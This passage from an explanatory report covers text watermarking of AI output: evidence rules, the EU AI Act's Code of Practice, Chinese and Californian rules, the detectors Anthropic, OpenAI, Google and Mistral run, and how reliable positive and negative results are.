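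Furman's committee has drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap for artificial intelligence. The party offering the output would have to show that it was based on sufficient data and that the method was reliable and was reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. The party would also have to give the other side enough notice to respond.

In May 2026, the committee decided to study the draft further instead of advancing it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Lawyers could also disagree about whether the rule would cover watermarks, because the draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that counts green tokens may not do any of these.

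Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The difference matters for watermarks because a printout can be a genuine record of the detector's output and still contain the wrong user number.

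Whatever rule applies, four safeguards would address most of the failures described above:

- **Preserved records.** When a dispute begins, the provider should keep the key, the tokenizer, the detector's settings, the relevant table entry and the account's logs. If detection depends on the model, it should keep the model too. The accuser should keep the text exactly as it arrived, because retyping it could change the tokens.
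- **An independent rerun.** An examiner who doesn't work for either side should repeat the extraction with the original key and check the key against a dated hash, if the provider published one. The court could mix the disputed letter with other texts and not tell the examiner which one matters.
- **A stated error rate.** The report should say how often the detector finds a mark in unmarked text and how often it returns the wrong complete number, for writing of the same kind and length. It should also give the number of users and texts searched, and say when the detector would have declined to answer. Bit accuracy alone tells a judge very little.
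- **Disclosure by court order.** A judge should review the watermark evidence before the provider names anyone, and limit the order to one account. The user should normally have a chance to object first. The court should keep the number itself confidential, since anyone able to extract identifiers could use it to find the user's other texts.

Batorski and colleagues also want safeguards against treating a watermark as conclusive when the stakes are high. For the threatening letter, police would still need evidence from outside the provider, such as the records of the email account that sent it.

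## What the law requires of detection tools

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a machine-readable form, and to make this output detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the limits of each kind of content, the cost and the state of the art.

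The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the amendment gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed. Providers don't have to mark text generated before August, so a great deal of model-written text will never carry a mark.

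A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### A mark without a detector is not enough

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they are the best evidence of how regulators will read it. Under the guidelines, a provider that marks its output doesn't comply unless it also makes a way to detect the mark available to people who may come across the content. The European Commission counts ordinary readers, researchers, journalists, civil society organisations and online platforms among those the rule is meant to help.

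The Commission wants providers to eventually use public, standard detectors that any third party can build and, ideally, run on their own device. No such standard exists yet for text watermarks, so for now a provider may use its own detector or a third party's.

The watermarks now in use seem unlikely to meet that aim, because a detector on the user's laptop would have to contain the secret key. A detector that is both local and secure would probably need a publicly verifiable watermark, but the signatures of Fairoze and colleagues are too long and fragile for most chatbot replies.

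The Commission excludes some model-written text from the marking duty, including source code, single words, captions and messages that pass only between machines. It also excludes translation and light editing such as grammar correction. Summaries and substantial rewriting do need a mark.

These boundaries affect what a negative result means. If a student rewords a marked essay with a second company's chatbot or has it translated, the original watermark will probably disappear. The second company has to add its own watermark, but the translation service does not.

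### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how to mark a text or who may use the detector. Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Six independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, published it on 10 June 2026. The European Commission describes the Code on its web page as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act.

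The Code nevertheless has practical force. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 8 and 9 July. Regulators will mainly check whether companies that signed the Code have done what they promised. A company that didn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and should compare its own measures with the Code's. It can expect more requests for information. But signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance, so a court could still find that a measure in the Code falls short of the Act.

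Under the Code, signatories must take any measure described with the word "will", while those described with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. Many of the provisions that would most help an outside verifier are only encouraged.

### Which texts get a watermark

Sub-measure 1.1.2 requires signatories to put an imperceptible watermark in everything except very short text. For what the Code calls free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply or the words on a web page, the limit is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because they consider current techniques to have at least basic reliability at that length, and they expect the limit to fall.

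Whether they are right depends on the watermark, since detection rates at this length ranged from 39 percent for the open-source SynthID-Text to 99 percent for VOW. The Code doesn't prescribe a scheme or a minimum detection rate.

Text in a Word document, a PDF or another file that can hold metadata needs a second mark. Sub-measure 1.1.1 requires the provider to record in the file that the content is AI-generated, then sign and time-stamp the record. An outsider can check this signature without the provider's help, as with C2PA's credentials, so an essay is much easier to verify as a downloaded PDF than as pasted text.

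### Who may run the detector

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to offer a detector, and Sub-measure 2.1.2 requires them to open it to the general public if the public may see the content. Under one of two exceptions, a provider may restrict the detector for a system, such as a company's internal assistant, whose output stays within a limited group, if the provider has effective safeguards against wider circulation.

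The other exception covers free-form text. Signatories may restrict detectors for these watermarks to the extent that the detectors are less reliable and robust and could give misleading results. They must still admit verified experts with a legitimate need. The Code's examples are:

- regulators and law enforcement authorities
- the media and fact-checkers
- trusted flaggers, which are organisations with official status for reporting illegal content online
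- independent researchers
- educational and research organisations
- civil society organisations

A school can therefore ask for access to check an essay. The list doesn't include students, courts or defence lawyers. It is open-ended, so a provider could give them access too, but an accused student would have to persuade the provider that they count as an expert.

The restriction has no fixed end date and lasts until better detectors become the state of the art. The provider will presumably be the first to judge whether that has happened, and a regulator may later disagree.

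Detection must normally be free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who sends a very large number of requests, if running the detector is expensive. The groups in the list above never pay, and signatories may not limit how many texts those groups submit.

Measure 3.3 encourages providers to limit queries as a defence against misuse. A provider that gives a newsroom or a university unlimited access loses that defence and would have to rely on other controls, such as watching for suspicious patterns and withdrawing access from people who misuse it.

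### Where the detector runs

A signatory can offer its detector as a public specification, as software to download, or as an online service that users in the EU can reach. The Code doesn't require the provider to host the service in the EU, so an American company could run it on American servers if it follows the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad.

For a watermark with a secret key, the online service is the only safe choice of the three. Even if the provider hid the key well inside downloadable software, users could run the software as often as they liked.

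With an online service, the provider sees every text people check. Sub-measure 2.1.3 requires the provider to treat each text as sensitive, delete it immediately after the test, and use it only for detection and a few other purposes, such as preventing abuse. Where feasible, the Code encourages providers to accept something computed from the text that doesn't reveal its meaning. VOW works roughly this way, but it requires the provider to adopt VOW's watermark.

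Deleting submitted text immediately protects a newspaper that submits a confidential letter, but the provider then can't show an auditor which text it tested, so anyone who expects a dispute has reason to keep their own exact copy.

### What a signed result proves

Until now, a provider could give a false answer about a watermark without leaving evidence. Sub-measure 2.1.2 partly changes this by requiring a signatory to supply its detector's answer, on request, as a digitally signed file. The file must contain at least a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time of the test.

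Suppose a school tests an essay and receives a signed answer of "marked". The student can check the signature to confirm that the school didn't invent the result. The hash also shows whether the school tested the essay the student handed in, since changing even one letter of the essay would change the hash. If the same detector later returns "not marked" for the same text, the two signed files prove that its answers conflict.

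The signature doesn't guarantee that the detector's answer is correct, and the file doesn't have to include the p-value, the threshold or anything that identifies the key. A second examiner would therefore know what the provider's detector reported but couldn't repeat the test. If the file also had to contain a hash of the key, a court that later obtained the key could at least confirm that the provider had used it.

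Measure 2.3 adds that the result must indicate, where feasible, whether it came from a watermark, metadata or another technique. This is useful because some optional detectors look for signs of machine writing instead of a mark, and Bontcheva and colleagues didn't consider these detectors mature enough to satisfy the Act by themselves. Providers may also report what share of a text is marked and where the marked parts are. The Code suggests showing this detail only to some users, to avoid confusing the public. A better reason to limit it is that, according to the research, detailed scores make forgery practical.

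### Finding the right detector

Someone who receives an anonymous text may have to try every provider's detector, and each additional detector raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts and their errors are independent, an unmarked text has almost a 10 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

Measure 3.4 gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose from four routes:

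Providers could agree on a standard interface, so that one website can forward a text to each relevant detector and interpret the answers. Each provider would still keep its key and run its own test. This would save the teacher effort but require as much trust as before, and more companies may see the essay.

With a **signpost**, the provider adds a second mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use. The teacher then consults only one company, which avoids most of the extra false alarms. But a mark that anyone can read is probably easy to copy, so it would be weak evidence of where a text came from. The public could also learn from it that a text was probably generated, even if the provider had restricted its real detector to experts.

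A shared detector recognises the watermarks of all the signatories that run it, and any other signatory can join. It could resemble the clearing-house that Räz proposed, except that the AI companies could run it themselves. A shared detector could make it harder for one provider to falsify an answer unnoticed if the others could see the calculation, but it would make little difference if each company's part stayed secret from the rest.

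**Another solution that works as well.** This leaves room for something nobody has yet designed.

None of these routes requires a provider to give its key to an outsider. The Code aims to let people find the right detector and understand its result, and a signatory can meet that aim without letting outsiders check the result independently.

Many companies build products on someone else's model. They may rely on the model maker's watermark and detector, but they remain responsible for compliance. A user may therefore get a result from one of these companies that was produced by the model maker's detector, and neither the user nor the company can repeat the test.

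### Testing by providers, supervision by authorities

Measure 4.2 requires signatories to test their watermarks and detectors before release and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. They must measure error rates on text of different lengths and kinds, including text that their system didn't generate. They must also test against edits such as word replacement, paraphrase and repeated translation, and against deliberate attempts to remove or copy the mark.

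The requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code sets no maximum error rate. Since paraphrasing defeats most text watermarks, a provider can presumably report poor results on paraphrased text and still comply. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may use their own. They may invite independent experts to take part, but don't have to. The Code doesn't clearly require providers to publish the results, so a teacher with access to a detector may still not know how often it is wrong.

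The AI Office supervises companies that make both the model and the product built on it, such as Google and Anthropic, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most others. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. If an authority makes a reasoned request, Measure 4.4 requires a signatory to hand over its documentation and give access to its marking and detection systems. The authority must keep trade secrets confidential.

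An authority with such access could collect fresh replies from a model, mix them with human writing and measure the detector's accuracy. This would expose a provider that doesn't mark its output or exaggerates how accurate its detector is. The Code doesn't state whether access includes the key. Without the key, the authority would have to rely on the provider's detector and couldn't independently check its result for a disputed letter. The Code also has no procedure for retesting an individual text when someone contests the result.

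The clearest transfer of a detector to an outsider happens when a company closes. Under Sub-measure 2.1.4 of the Code, a signatory that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one recognises old marks. If it stops offering its detector without a replacement, it must make that detector available to the authorities so that they can keep testing old text. For a secret-key watermark, this means handing over the key in some form. For a scheme like QuantileMark, the authority would also need the model. The same arrangement could work while a company is still in business, but the Code doesn't require it.

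### Whether any rule requires naming the user

Article 50(2) concerns whether a machine generated the content, and the European Commission states that it does not concern "who created the content". Providers shouldn't process information about the creator for marking and detection, and they must delete any other personal data once detection is complete. A user number that the provider can match to an account is very likely personal data, so a provider couldn't easily use the marking rule to justify embedding one. It would need a separate reason that satisfies European data protection law.

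The Code likewise encourages signatories to include the company's name, the system's name and the time in a file's metadata, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks to include personal details, the Code recommends storing them separately from the AI mark.

Measure 2.3 requires detectors to report any additional information that the watermark contains. Read literally, it would make a detector show a hidden user number to anyone who tested the text. Data protection law would probably prevent that, but the measure is another reason for signatories to keep user numbers out of their watermarks.

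Providers may also keep a searchable store of their outputs, as Krishna and colleagues proposed, but only in addition to marking them. Sub-measure 1.1.3 limits the store to outputs and gives users control over what it records and how long it keeps them. Bontcheva and colleagues add that the clause creates no general duty to retain prompts. A store that users can switch off is of little use for tracing someone who expects to be investigated.

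China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, come closer to tracing. They require providers to put their name or code and a content number in a file's metadata. The number identifies the content, but a provider that logs which account received it could find the user. The measures encourage but don't require watermarks, and the metadata is lost when someone copies the text out of the file. Under Article 9, a provider may supply content without the visible AI label if a user asks for it, but must log who received it and keep the log for at least six months. The provider can then identify the user from its log, even if the mark contains nothing that identifies them.

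### California's public tool

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European rule. Within weeks, the state amended it through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed an exemption for systems with a million monthly users or fewer. The Act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

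SB 1000 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) requires these providers to offer a free public tool for checking whether their system created or altered content. People must be able to upload the content or link to it, and to use the tool from other software. A provider may limit access to address demonstrable security risks or prevent malicious use, but it can't require personal information beyond what is strictly necessary. Limiting the tool to verified journalists and teachers would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

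The detection tool has to cover only images, video and audio. As TechInformed points out, a company that makes a text generator falls within the Act's definition of a provider, but it has no duty to mark or detect its text. An earlier draft of the bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB942*, would have required the tool to cover text too.

| | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Watermark required above 200 tokens | No marking or detection required |
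| Who can use the detector | The public, but providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts | The public, with limits to prevent security risks and misuse |
| Cost | Free, except for heavy use of some small providers' detectors | Free |
| Contents of the hidden mark | That the content is AI-generated. Provider, system and time are encouraged | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier |
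| Personal information | Discouraged in metadata | The tool may show it only if the person has expressly consented |
| Penalty | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The unique identifier resembles China's content number. SB 1000 doesn't require it to identify a user, and the tool may freely report only information that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. A provider could still keep a private record of which account received each identifier, but it couldn't use the verification tool to gather more personal information about the people who check content than the Act requires.

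According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), an earlier amendment to California's law requires large online platforms to detect and display standard provenance data starting on 1 January 2027. This data includes any digital signature and whether AI generated the file. Platforms can verify signed data without relying on the word of the company that made the file, though this doesn't help with plain text.

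The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the Code's marking rules, who described them as aligned with California's. The two sets of rules do largely align for pictures and recordings. But California requires nothing for text, while Europe requires a watermark that many people may not be allowed to check.

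### Should the Code allow restricted text detectors?

The first argument for restricting access to detectors is that an open detector would have many users. If they checked a million human-written texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Many users would take a flag as proof of cheating, and others would take a negative result as proof that a person wrote the text. A fact-checker who uses the tool every week is more likely to know its limits than a parent who uses it once.

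Restricting access to the detector also makes it easier to stop people from probing it. Without the exception, the drafters might have had to exempt plain text from watermarking altogether, as California did, and a watermark that only some people can check is more useful than none.

But the reliability argument is weaker than it looks. With the stricter threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, a million human-written texts would produce around 30 false alarms instead of 10,000. The detector would miss more watermarked texts, but it could report "no watermark found" and explain that this doesn't show a person wrote the text. People would still misread some results, and the provider could study how often.

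The experts on the Code's list aren't necessarily experts in statistics. A school qualifies whether or not its staff understand statistics, and a false alarm at a school is likely to lead to an accusation. If access is restricted, the person accused can't use the detector that the school used. Restricting access also creates a bad incentive, because a less reliable detector gives its provider stronger grounds for denying the public access. The provider measures that reliability itself, on its own benchmarks, and has commercial reasons to prefer a detector that few people use.

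The Commission's guidelines require detection to be available to the people who may be exposed to the content, which for a chatbot's text means nearly everyone, but the Code permits a provider to exclude most of them. Because the Commission found the Code adequate, a provider that signs it is probably safe from regulators for now, but a court could apply the guidelines' broader requirement.

The exception is therefore hard to justify when the detector gives only a yes-or-no answer at a strict threshold. A provider that restricts its detector could remove the worst unfairness without waiting for new rules, by letting anyone accused using the detector submit the disputed text and their own earlier drafts and receive the same signed result as the accuser.

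## Who can use the providers' detectors in 2026

As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved users run the detectors for ChatGPT's and Claude's watermarks, as the Code of Practice allows. A teacher would therefore need approval before checking a suspicious essay. Google's public checker apparently doesn't accept text, and it is unclear who outside Mistral can run its detector.

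| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | SynthID-Text | Keyrings |
| Where text carries the mark | Worldwide, on 19 listed models | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers anywhere who opt in | Most of Google's generated text | Vibe, including text from other companies' models |
| User information in the mark | None, according to Anthropic | None, according to OpenAI | None in the published scheme | None in the published scheme |
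| Who may test text | Listed kinds of organisation and some business customers, on application | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Apparently not the public | Unclear |
| What the test reports | Whether it finds a Claude mark | Whether it finds an OpenAI mark | "Watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain" in the open-source version | A p-value |
| What the company has published | Explanations, but no detection rates | A technical report and some detection rates, with code to follow | A paper and code | The method, test results and proofs |

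### Who gets access

Anthropic's current help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, describes the text detector as a private preview. Applications are open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses can also apply if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date.

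OpenAI announced textGrain and opened applications for its detector on 5 October 2026. The company decides on each application individually, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). People who test a text learn whether it carries OpenAI's watermark, but not who generated it or what that person discussed with the model.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region, while OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU. Customers who use OpenAI's models through the programming interface (API) have to switch the watermark on. OpenAI's detector might therefore recognise a ChatGPT essay handed in by a student in Berlin, but one handed in by a student in Boston would normally have no watermark.

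The evidence is weaker for Google. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Google puts SynthID marks in most of the text it generates. According to a guide from the proofreading company Vappingo, the public check in Gemini accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text. Google may still let selected experts test text. The open-source version of SynthID-Text is no substitute, because it recognises only marks made with a key its user has.

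Mistral has published its statistical test, TextOrca, in enough detail for other researchers to study it. But anyone who wants to test text from Vibe also needs Mistral's keys.

Providers are more open with content other than text. Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker to look for Claude's signed credential in a file, and OpenAI has public tools for images and audio. A teacher could check a chart that Claude drew for an essay, but not the paragraph beneath it. Checking a signed credential doesn't require a secret key, so a provider can easily let everyone do it. But OpenAI's image and audio tools also look for invisible watermarks, so relying on a secret key doesn't by itself prevent a company from offering a public checker. OpenAI says it treats text differently because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it.

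A teacher with access to every large provider's detector would still miss text from smaller companies. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that run the same open model, each with its own key. Somebody who found a text online might have to check it with all 100 detectors, and each additional detector would raise the chance of a false alarm.

### How textGrain works

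*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan [樊], 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about OpenAI's watermark, includes an interview with Xiang Li, the first author of the company's technical report. Li explains the principle with a sentence about the weather, in which the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over all keys, each word still appears half of the time.

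The full method works with groups of words. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it mathematically. At every token, the software does the following:

1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with pseudorandom scores, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
2. It calculates how likely each block should be in each column, favouring combinations with high scores. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability that the model gave it.
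3. It picks one column, which the detector can later work out again.
4. It uses ordinary randomness to draw a block with that column's probabilities, then draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

The second step also has an entropy budget, which limits how much the key can reduce the entropy of the model's word choices. An even choice between "warm" and "cold" has 1 bit of entropy. If the key shifts the odds to 70 to 30, 0.88 bits remain, a reduction of 12 percent. In the Gumbel scheme, the key removes all of the entropy. A larger budget makes textGrain easier to detect but leaves less variety between repeated answers.

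The detector rebuilds the table and looks up the score for the block and column at each token. It converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the results as a Gumbel detector does. This published test requires the key and the text but not the model, so a court that had OpenAI's key could run it too.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found that when a fixed share of a text keeps its watermark, a detector that adds up the scores has a chance of missing the watermark that falls more slowly with length than it could. They propose another test that uses the same scores and makes this chance fall as fast as possible, so the holder of the key could probably get stronger evidence from text that OpenAI has already marked. Their results describe what happens as texts become very long, and don't predict how many 400-token essays a detector would catch.

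### How often the detector finds the mark

OpenAI reported the following results, as Rijo and Fan describe them. The detector's target false positive rate was 1 percent.

| Passage | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
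| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

The unedited texts in the editing test scored 92 percent instead of 95, probably because they also covered other subjects. OpenAI says detection is substantially worse for mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase an answer.

The steep fall after editing is consistent with each token's score depending on several earlier tokens. With a hash of the previous four tokens, replacing a tenth of the tokens at random would leave 59 percent of positions intact (0.9⁵), and replacing a quarter would leave 24 percent.

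These rates may not apply to every language in the EU. Li told Fan that the method could work in any language, but that settings tuned on English would need recalibrating for Chinese because its vocabulary and habits of expression differ. The same could be true of Finnish or Hungarian.

According to Rijo, OpenAI also says that its textGrain watermark matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Mistral published figures from its own tests, in which its Keyrings watermark beat both textGrain and SynthID-Text. Anthropic has given no detection rate for Claude's watermark in either of its explanations.

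### What a positive result is worth

A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate can be wrong in more than 1 percent of its positive results. Suppose a school tests 1,000 essays of 200 tokens with such a detector, which catches 80 percent of marked texts. If 100 of the essays are marked, the detector flags 80 of them and about 9 of the 900 unmarked ones. About 90 percent of the positive results (80 of 89) are then correct.

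At another school, only one essay in a hundred is marked. The detector flags 8 of the 10 marked essays and about 10 of the 990 unmarked ones, so a positive result is right only about 45 percent of the time. The general formula is

P(marked | positive) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of texts that are marked, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

| Detector | One text in ten marked | One text in a hundred marked |
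|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 1% false positives | 90% | 45% |
| 17% detection, 1% false positives | 65% | 15% |
| 91% detection, 0.1% false positives | 99% | 90% |

The second row uses OpenAI's detection rate for texts in which a quarter of the words were replaced with synonyms. Editing makes the detector miss more watermarked essays but doesn't reduce false alarms, so a larger share of the positive results are wrong. The third row uses the lower end of Mistral's results for 256-token texts and shows how much a stricter threshold can help.

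The school usually doesn't know how many of its essays are marked. The number depends partly on where the provider applies its watermark. A school in Boston will probably receive fewer essays with OpenAI's mark than a similar school in Berlin, so a positive result from the same detector is less reliable in Boston. If a school tests only essays it has some reason to suspect, a larger share of them will be marked and a positive result will be more reliable.

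In his guide for Brookings, Srinivasan warns that even a 1 percent false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education. At that rate, a school that tests 30 unwatermarked essays a week for 40 weeks should expect about 12 false alarms. A positive result from such a detector may justify asking a student about an essay, but it is too weak to justify punishment by itself.

### Proofread and translated text

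A detector may correctly find a watermark in text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a release itself and uses Claude only to clean it up, translate it or format it. The release could then carry Claude's watermark.

How likely this is depends on how many words Claude chooses. Claude chooses only a few words when correcting grammar but, as Anthropic explains, every word when translating. As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose a 400-token essay has a green-list watermark, and 62.5 percent of the tokens the model chooses are green, compared with half of the rest.

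| What the model did | Tokens it chose | Expected green tokens | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar | 20 | 202.5 | 0.25 |
| Rewrote half of the essay | 200 | 225 | 2.5 |
| Translated the essay | 400 | 250 | 5.0 |

At a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector reports a watermark when z exceeds about 2.33. It would almost never flag the grammar corrections, would flag the half-rewritten essay slightly more than half the time, and would almost always flag the translation. Claude's watermark works differently, so its exact results would differ.

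Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark flags text that Claude only proofread, although the Act exempts such text. This is somewhat overstated for light proofreading, since a detector would usually miss the mark, but Anthropic's current terms list proofreading among the uses that can leave one. The objection is stronger for translation, which leaves a full-strength mark even though the Commission's guidelines also exempt it from marking.

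Translation can make the test misleading. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English version will probably test positive. If another student has Claude write the essay in Polish and then translates it with a service that doesn't watermark its output, the English version will probably test negative, even though that student did much less of the work.

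OpenAI's watermark has the same limitation. Li told Fan that the detector measures only the statistical relationship between words and the key, so it can't distinguish an essay that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model polished. The detector also can't be used to determine what share of a text the model wrote. A school that allows students to use AI for language help would need to see drafts or notes to find out whether a student had broken its rules.

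### When the detector finds nothing

A negative result is often even harder to interpret. Even a long, unedited text from the detector's provider may come from a model whose output wasn't watermarked at the time. It may come from a ChatGPT user outside the EU, or from an OpenAI API customer who hadn't switched the watermark on. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't said which ChatGPT and Codex output is eligible for watermarking.

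Anthropic has extended its watermark to many older models. On six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may not work reliably if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings. The developer of an essay-writing app could weaken the watermark this way, perhaps unintentionally.

In the first school, where 100 of the 1,000 essays were watermarked, the detector would miss 20 of the watermarked essays and give 911 negative results in all. If every AI-written essay were watermarked, only about 2 percent of the essays with negative results would be AI-written. Suppose instead that another 100 of the 1,000 essays came from models or services without this watermark. About 99 of these would also test negative, and around 13 percent of the essays with negative results would then be AI-written. The detector would have made no additional mistakes, because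 it tests only for one provider's watermark.

### What restricted access achieves and prevents

OpenAI says it is keeping the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The base-rate example supports this concern, but a school with access would face the same risk. Training users and explaining the result would help more directly than checking what kind of organisation they work for.

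Another reason Li gave Fan is that people could keep rewording and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer found the mark. Even if OpenAI widened access, Li would limit who could use the detector and how often, and provide rules for interpreting the results.

The risk is real but probably modest for a detector that answers only yes or no, as Milis and colleagues found for another watermark. OpenAI's editing results also suggest that the risk is modest, because someone who replaces a quarter of the words in a 400-token text already escapes detection 83 percent of the time without consulting the detector. Li thinks textGrain is useful mostly against people who copy and paste AI text without altering it, and those people wouldn't probe a detector.

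The restriction also affects people who have no interest in removing a mark. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed the Gumbel scheme, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) offers readers a small web page that demonstrates how detection works. A student can learn from such a demonstration what a watermark test does, but can't use it to find out whether their own essay would pass Anthropic's test.

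People without access may instead use commercial AI detectors such as Pangram, which look for typical features of machine writing. These detectors can recognise text from providers that don't use a watermark, but they may also lead to false accusations against people whose style resembles a model's. Someone accused because of such a tool would have good reason to want a watermark test as well, although a negative result wouldn't clear them.

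OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. Researchers could then watermark text with their own keys and measure how well the watermark survives editing in different languages. That would help them check OpenAI's claims about the method, but not test a disputed ChatGPT answer, because ChatGPT's watermark is made with OpenAI's key.

### Whether outsiders have tested the detectors

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the text detectors that Anthropic and OpenAI run. The closest evidence for Claude is Nemecek and colleagues' test of the open-source SynthID-Text, but Claude's detection rate could be higher or lower because the model, settings and detector all differ.

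Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analysed textGrain's published test mathematically but did not try OpenAI's detector. They work at the University of Pennsylvania, where Li was also a researcher. Mistral compared textGrain with its own watermark on models it could run itself, but Mistral competes with OpenAI.

An approved research group could run a much more useful test by trying the real detectors on texts of known origin. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent should flag about 100 of 10,000 human texts, give or take 20. With 1,000 watermarked passages, the group could measure a detection rate of 80 percent to within about 2.5 percentage points. It should repeat the test in several languages and include human essays that a model had proofread or translated, since schools will probably see many of these.
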